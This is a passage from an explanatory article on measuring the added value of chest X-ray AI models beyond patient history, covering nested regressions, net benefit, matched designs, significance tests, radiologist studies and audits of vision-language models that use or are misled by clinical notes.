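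| High-risk patients are less often ill (10% against 50%) | 0.65 | 0.80 |

The last case could arise at a hospital that gives every patient with a pacemaker a routine yearly X-ray but X-rays other people only when they fall ill. Using the context gains 0.06 at the original hospital and loses 0.15 at this one.

The case for using context is strongest where no clinician will add it, but those are often the places where the link between context and disease is least likely to hold. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* describes models trained at well-equipped referral centers and then moved to district hospitals or mobile screening units, which use different machines and label images differently. Patients at such a unit may have had little earlier treatment, so the absence of a pacemaker or surgical wires would be weak evidence of good health.

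Some kinds of context are more dependable than others. The link between age and heart disease should hold in most hospitals, though its strength will vary. The scanner used or a code stamped on the image predicts disease only because of local routines. A chest drain is a poor guide even if every hospital uses drains in the same way, because doctors usually insert one after they have made the diagnosis.

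A hospital that wants the software to use patient history would usually do better to supply it as a separate input. Staff could then see what the model received and adjust for local disease rates. A model that infers the history from pixels makes the same adjustment for every hospital, and nobody can easily tell when that adjustment is no longer correct.

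## Measuring added value directly

A hospital with access to a patient's history can make a prediction before anyone takes an X-ray. It needs to know how much an image model's score improves that prediction. The direct way to measure this is to predict the label from history, predict it again from history and image score together, and compare the two predictions on real patients. Balanced AUROC doesn't measure the improvement, because it evaluates the image model alone, in an artificial population where history doesn't predict the label.

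### Predicting with and without the image

The comparison uses the same history-only model as a balanced test, but leaves the test set as it is:

1. Estimate each patient's pre-test probability *p* from the history.
2. Run the finished image model on patients outside its training set and record its score *s*.
3. Use some of these patients to fit two logistic regressions, one with history alone and one with history and the image score.
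4. Apply both regressions to the standard test set, without matching or weights.

With *L* for the log-odds of the pre-test probability, log(p ÷ (1 − p)), the regressions are:

log-odds from history = a₀ + b₀·L

log-odds from history and image = a₁ + b₁·L + c·s

Statisticians call these models nested, because setting *c* to 0 turns the second into the first. The first regression is needed because *p* may be badly calibrated. If *p* were used as it stands, the second regression would correct the calibration, and the correction would look like a benefit of the image. Step 2 requires new patients because an image model does unusually well on its training cases, so a regression fitted to them would give its score too much weight. In the data of Wang and colleagues, the 21,239 validation images could serve for step 3. Adding a term for *L* × *s* allows the same score to count for more in some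 patients than in others.

Subtracting the AUROC of history from that of the image is no substitute for measuring added value directly. Sloan and colleagues trained versions of their classifier with different inputs, which allows a direct comparison. The last column gives mean average precision, which summarizes the share of flagged cases that are truly positive as the threshold loosens.

| Input | AUROC | Mean average precision |
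|---|---|---|
| Indication | 0.745 | 0.268 |
| Images | 0.859 | 0.392 |
| Images and indication | 0.903 | 0.551 |
| Images, indication and vital signs | 0.916 | 0.576 |

Using the images alone gave an AUROC 0.114 higher than using the indication alone. Adding the images to the indication raised the AUROC by 0.158. Adding the indication to the images raised it by only 0.044, though the gain in average precision was large. Some of that gain may reflect the indication's influence on the labels.

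Wang and colleagues do not appear to have combined their history-only and image models. For lung lesions, the image model has a lower AUROC than history alone, but combining the two may still improve on history alone, because the image model scored around 0.7 within each stratum of pre-test probability. If both scores follow bell curves of equal width and are independent among patients with the same label, an AUROC of 0.80 from history (the XGBoost figure) and 0.70 from the image would give about 0.84 together. This is a rough estimate, and anyone with the data could measure the actual value.

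### Four measures of improvement

The log-likelihood adds up, over all test patients, the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. If *q* is the predicted probability and *y* is 1 for a positive label and 0 for a negative one, it is:

log-likelihood = Σ [y · log q + (1 − y) · log(1 − q)]

Values closer to 0 are better. The measure penalizes confident wrong predictions heavily, and it can detect small improvements that barely change the ranking of patients.

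AUROC and calibration work as before. Researchers need both because a combined model may rank patients better than patient history alone does and still give probabilities that are too extreme.

Net benefit measures the effect on decisions. It requires a threshold *t*, the probability of disease above which a doctor would act, for example by ordering a follow-up scan:

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t ÷ (1 − t)) ÷ number of patients

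At a threshold of 20%, *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) is one quarter, so four needless scans cancel out the benefit of finding one ill patient. Among the 2,000 patients, doctors using history alone would scan the whole high-risk group, which contains 500 ill and 500 healthy patients. The net benefit is (500 − 125) ÷ 2,000, or 188 per 1,000 patients. Scanning everybody would give 125 per 1,000, and scanning nobody would give 0. An image model is useful at this threshold only if it raises the net benefit above 188 per 1,000. Whether the model is useful can depend on the threshold, so researchers should choose a range of plausible thresholds with doctors before seeing the results.

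### Two models in opposite order

Balanced AUROC and added value can rank two models differently. Suppose Model A responds only to the disease and has an AUROC of 0.80 in every comparison between risk groups. Model B is better at recognizing the disease, with an AUROC of 0.85 among patients of equal risk, but it also gives high-risk patients much higher scores. It ranks a high-risk positive above a low-risk negative almost every time, and a low-risk positive above a high-risk negative only 15% of the time. With bell-curve scores, the 2,000 patients give these results:

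| Measure | History alone | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the image score alone, standard set | – | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| AUROC of the image score alone, reweighted set | – | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| AUROC of the image score alone, matched set | – | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| AUROC with history, standard set | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Log-likelihood with history | −1,020 | −810 | −720 |
| Net benefit with history, per 1,000 patients | 188 | 207 | 219 |

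Model A does better on both balanced sets, but Model B adds more to the history by every measure. Once the regression includes the risk group, it can subtract the extra points that Model B gives to high-risk patients, leaving B's better recognition of the disease. The difference in net benefit is equivalent to finding 12 more ill patients per 1,000 with no additional false alarms. Both combined models are perfectly calibrated here because the example assumes that the regression has the right form.

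The covariate-adjusted AUROC, which compares only patients of equal risk, would also have ranked Model B first. But it can't show how much Model B's better recognition would add in a particular hospital, where the history may already be enough to diagnose most patients.

The two approaches gave conflicting results for the New York hip-fracture model. The model did no better than chance on its most thoroughly balanced test set, but adding its score to the other data still improved fracture predictions.

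### Why matching complicates the comparison

Added value is hard to measure on the matched set that researchers have already built, because matching removes the predictive power of the history, which is the baseline that the image has to improve on. In *Matching in studies of classification accuracy* (2008), Janes and Pepe warn that matching "greatly complicates" estimates of incremental value, their term for added value.

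In the example, history alone scores 0.74 on the standard set, and adding Model A raises the score to 0.87, a gain of 0.13. On the matched set, history alone scores 0.50. If researchers refit the regressions on this set, history and Model A together score 0.80, so the image appears to add 0.30. If they keep the regression from the standard data, the combination scores 0.76 and the apparent gain is 0.26. Either way, the matched set exaggerates the added value because a doctor in that population would learn nothing from the notes.

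Researchers can undo the sampling by weighting each retained negative by the number of patients it represents, if they know that number. Rentroia-Pacheco and colleagues did this. In one of their designs, which closely resembles context matching, they matched controls to cases on breast cancer risk estimated without genetic data, then evaluated a model that included genetic data.

Some studies have good reason to match despite this. Janes and Pepe found that matching is often the most efficient way to choose patients for measuring a new marker. Bansal and Pepe (2013), in *Estimating improvement in prediction with matched case control designs*, found in simulations that matching made most measures of improvement more precise but some less precise, and that the advantage shrank with more controls per case. Efficiency matters when each measurement uses up a stored blood sample. Running an image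 model on another thousand stored X-rays costs almost nothing, so there is little reason to discard any. Janes and colleagues also treat covariate adjustment and incremental value as separate analyses, and combine the marker with the covariates only in the second.

### Testing the difference

Researchers can test added value in a regression or by comparing AUROCs, and the two tests often disagree. Vickers, Cronin and Begg (2011), in *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers*, cite a study of whether body mass index helps predict aggressive prostate cancer. Body mass index was significant in the regression (p = 0.001), but the rise in AUROC from 0.718 to 0.725 was not (p = 0.6).

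To find out why, Vickers and colleagues repeatedly simulated 500 patients with an established predictor and a new one. They compared the likelihood ratio test, which checks whether the new predictor improves the fit of the regression, with DeLong's test for AUROCs. As *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* explains, DeLong's test divides the difference between two AUROCs by its standard error, taking into account that both come from the same patients. When the new predictor was useless, the likelihood ratio test gave a false alarm about 5% of the time, as it should, but DeLong's test did so less than 1% of the time. DeLong's test was also less likely to detect a useful predictor. In one setting, it did so in 36% of simulations, compared with 91% for the likelihood ratio test.

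The problem was partly in how Vickers and colleagues used DeLong's test. Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013), in *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, point out that the test is meant for finished models and new patients, whereas Vickers and colleagues had fitted and tested their models on the same data. When Chen and colleagues simulated finished models of equal quality, the test's false-alarm rate was between 5.0% and 5.5%. They also found that the likelihood ratio test is too lenient in small samples, with a false-alarm rate of 10% for 16 predictors and 90 patients.

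DeLong's test is defensible for an image model with a separate test set, but it tests something narrower than the regression does. A significant likelihood ratio test means that the image score contains some information beyond the history, while a significant DeLong test means that this particular combination of score and history ranks new patients better than history alone. Neither test in its usual form accounts for repeated X-rays of one patient, so a bootstrap by patient is safer. With 20,000 images, almost any real difference will be significant, so the size of the difference matters more than its significance. Vickers and colleagues recommend checking significance in the regression first, then the increase in AUROC, and finally the effect on decisions.

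### Counting the history twice

The nested comparison measures what a perfect user could gain from the image score. A doctor who combines the score with the history by intuition may gain less, or even lose.

The correct way to update on a score *S* is to multiply the odds from the history *C* by a likelihood ratio for patients with that history:

odds after the score = odds given C × P(S | ill, C) ÷ P(S | healthy, C)

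Published studies usually report only the ratio for all patients, P(S | ill) ÷ P(S | healthy). If high-risk patients tend to score higher, this ratio includes some of the evidence from the history. If the model recovers only the risk group, all of the evidence in the ratio comes from the history.

The errors are subtler when the model has real skill. The earlier yes-or-no model flags 80% of the positives in both risk groups, but it flags 10% of the negatives in the low-risk group and 40% in the high-risk group. Its likelihood ratio over all patients is 3.9, but the correct ratio is 8 for low-risk patients and 2 for high-risk patients.

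| Patient | Risk from history | If flagged, doctor's estimate | If flagged, true risk | If not flagged, doctor's estimate | If not flagged, true risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 10% | 30% | 47% | 2.7% | 2.4% |
| High-risk | 50% | 79% | 67% | 20% | 25% |

The doctor overreacts to the score in high-risk patients, whether or not they are flagged, and gives a flag too little weight in low-risk patients. A doctor who treats only when the estimated probability of disease is at least 40% would leave all 170 flagged low-risk patients untreated, although 80 of them are ill. Publishing separate likelihood ratios for each level of pre-test probability would prevent these errors, as would software that shows the combined estimate.

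### Radiologists with history and AI predictions

The best evidence on how experts combine patient history with AI predictions comes from an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, in which history improved radiologists' diagnoses but AI predictions did not. The radiologists read chest X-rays under four conditions: the image alone, with the history, with AI predictions, and with both. The history consisted of the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI predictions came from a network trained only on X-rays. The researchers told the radiologists this and showed them 50 examples of the network's output.

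Radiologists differ a lot in skill, so the team compared each one's readings across conditions. In one version of the experiment, everyone read 60 cases under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same case. In another, they read each case first without AI and then with it. The team judged accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

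The average effect of about zero hid gains and losses. AI predictions improved diagnoses when the AI was confident and made them worse when it was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed those who were confident. A person who updated correctly could not lose on average from extra information, so Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of the errors:

log-odds after AI = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI prediction) + d × log-odds before AI

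Correct updating means that *b* and *d* are both 1 and that the likelihood ratio accounts for what the radiologist already knows. In the best-fitting model, *b* was smaller than *d*, meaning that radiologists gave the AI too little weight. The model also used the likelihood ratio calculated across all patients, which is the error in the table above. Agarwal and colleagues prove that AI assistance would still help if underweighting were the only error, but treating overlapping information as independent can make it harmful.

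*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches the same theoretical conclusion, that extra information can worsen decisions when people fail to notice the overlap. Underweighting also seems to be common outside radiology. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports it among participants in a separate experiment on AI recommendations.

The two errors can partly cancel out. If a doctor gives the flag in the example half its proper weight (*b* = 0.5), the estimate for a flagged high-risk patient falls from 79% to 66%, which is almost right. But the estimate for a flagged low-risk patient falls from 30% to 18%, even further from the true 47%. Training doctors to trust the AI more would therefore help some patients and harm others.

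Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the information properly, most cases should go either to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone. Radiologists could instead enter their own estimate and let software combine it with the AI prediction. The team left this option for later work because radiologists might change what they report if they knew how the software would use it.

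The experiment doesn't show how much harm a model does by recovering the history from the image. The patients had no earlier X-rays, so their images probably contained fewer traces of old treatment than the Boston images. The team also did not separate the overlap caused by recovering the history from the ordinary overlap between two readers looking at the same lungs. The five experts who set the standard had also seen the history, which may have made it look somewhat more useful than it was.

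### When the model reads text too

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and answers in words. Hospitals can give it the patient's notes directly, and a fall in AUROC on a balanced set then no longer indicates a problem. The correct combination of history and Model A scores 0.87 on the standard set but 0.73 on the reweighted set, below the 0.80 of the image score alone, because it uses a history that is no longer informative. For these models, the useful comparison is between text alone, image alone and both, on unmodified data.

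Many tests of such models omit the text-only baseline. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, an audit published in June 2026, included it. The first version covered nine systems and reported that a text-only model came within 5.7 percentage points of the best system that received images. The revised version covers eight systems and uses 2,548 yes-or-no questions, mostly about whether a finding is present. The table gives results for seven of the eight systems, in percent. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so a model that always gives the same answer gets 50%. Here it is calculated on the questions that require the image.

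| System | Input | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Correct answers changed, opposite label | Correct answers changed, same label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | Image and question | 68.8 | 63.4 | 53.6 | 22.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Image and question | 65.0 | 61.0 | 48.4 | 25.7 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | Image and question | 58.2 | 57.4 | 53.5 | 23.9 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | Image and question | 47.9 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 |
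| Mistral-Small-4-119B | Image and question | 46.6 | 48.9 | 15.0 | 13.6 |
| MedGemma-27B-text | Question | 55.3 | 53.0 | – | – |
| RAD-DINO with a simple classifier | Image | 72.2 | 66.0 | 59.5 | 17.7 |

RAD-DINO answered only the questions about findings, so its accuracy is not strictly comparable with the others'. The last two columns come from swapping the X-ray for another patient's while keeping the question. An ideal model would change every correct answer when the new image has the opposite label and none when it has the same label. LLaVA-Med answered yes whatever the image. Mistral's answers changed about equally often under both swaps, so they did not depend on whether the disease was present. The other systems that received images used them, but kept about half of their correct answers when the new image had the opposite label.

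The text-only model did best where the answers were unbalanced. On 452 questions about findings that were all present, it scored 91.8%, higher than any of the three vision-language models that used the image, though always answering "yes" would have scored 100%. Its AUROC was 0.59 over all questions but exactly 0.50 among questions about the same finding. As with the risk groups, the overall AUROC reflects differences between findings, since each question names the finding and "yes" was the correct answer more often for some findings than for others.

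The team also covered parts of the image. For the three vision-language models that used the image, hiding the region a radiologist had marked changed 17.5% to 33.5% of their correct answers, while hiding an equally large area in a corner changed 3% to 10%. The marks were imprecise. Two radiologists each checked 120 of them and judged that only 58 and 47, respectively, covered the main site of the finding. When the team replaced the X-ray with a photograph of a cat, Gemma mostly declined to answer, usually giving the reason that "there is no chest".

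The revision weakens the first version's main claim, that a text-only model was statistically indistinguishable from a radiologist. The best vision-language model now leads the text-only model by 13.5 points. Two radiologists read 200 cases, half of them with the finding, and scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored 50% to 73%.

Swapping images can show whether a particular answer depends on the image at all, which a balanced set cannot, but it doesn't show which part of the image matters. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* acknowledges that the replacement X-rays were matched only on the label, so they may also have differed in devices and other findings. A model that recognized effusions by pacemakers could therefore pass the swap test. Choosing a replacement from a patient with the opposite label but the same pre-test probability would combine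 the swap with context balancing. The text-only baseline would also need the patient's notes, since the questions in the audit contained almost no history.

### When the history is misleading

A model that receives notes may also rely on them too heavily. Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) tested this in *MC-CXR* with 240 chest X-rays and ten vision-language models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model first chose one of 12 labels from the image alone. It then received the same image with added context, either reliable or altered to suggest a specific wrong label. A radiologist selected each wrong label to be plausible but absent from the patient's report.

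The table covers only cases that a model first answered correctly. It gives the share of those answers that became wrong, averaged over the models, and how often the new answer was the suggested one.

| Context | Became wrong, reliable context | Became wrong, misleading context | New answer followed the misleading context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the X-ray | 31.3% | 45.6% | 64.2% |
| Earlier report | 28.1% | 60.9% | 64.7% |
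| Preliminary note | 13.3% | 78.1% | 85.3% |
| Earlier X-ray | 29.2% | 35.7% | 18.0% |
| Arrow on the image | 42.4% | 61.7% | 16.5% |

Misleading text drew the models towards a particular wrong answer, while misleading images mostly changed their answers without steering them to the suggested one. By chance alone, a wrong answer would match the suggestion about 9% of the time. The reliable column shows how often answers changed even when the added context was genuine. For example, a misleading earlier X-ray changed answers only 6.5 percentage points more often than a genuine one.

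The models were poor at the basic task. Their image-only accuracy ranged from 8.3%, the rate expected from guessing, to 35.8%. Some of the "correct" first answers were therefore luck, and for one model the analysis rests on only 20 cases. Following the text was also sometimes reasonable. A model that is right a third of the time from the image should usually defer to a preliminary note, if such notes are usually right. Lee and colleagues score this as an error because they know the note is false, but the model had no warning. GPT-5.5 changed its answer less often when the prompt alerted it to possible conflicts.

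*MC-CXR* therefore measures how a model resolves a conflict between history and image in a single patient. A balanced set can't do this, because it leaves every patient's history intact and changes only which patients count. The conflict rates can't be converted directly into rates of harm, since nobody knows how often notes in a real hospital point to the wrong disease. To estimate the harm, a hospital could run the model on its own consecutive patients with and without their notes, and have radiologists review the cases where the answer changed.
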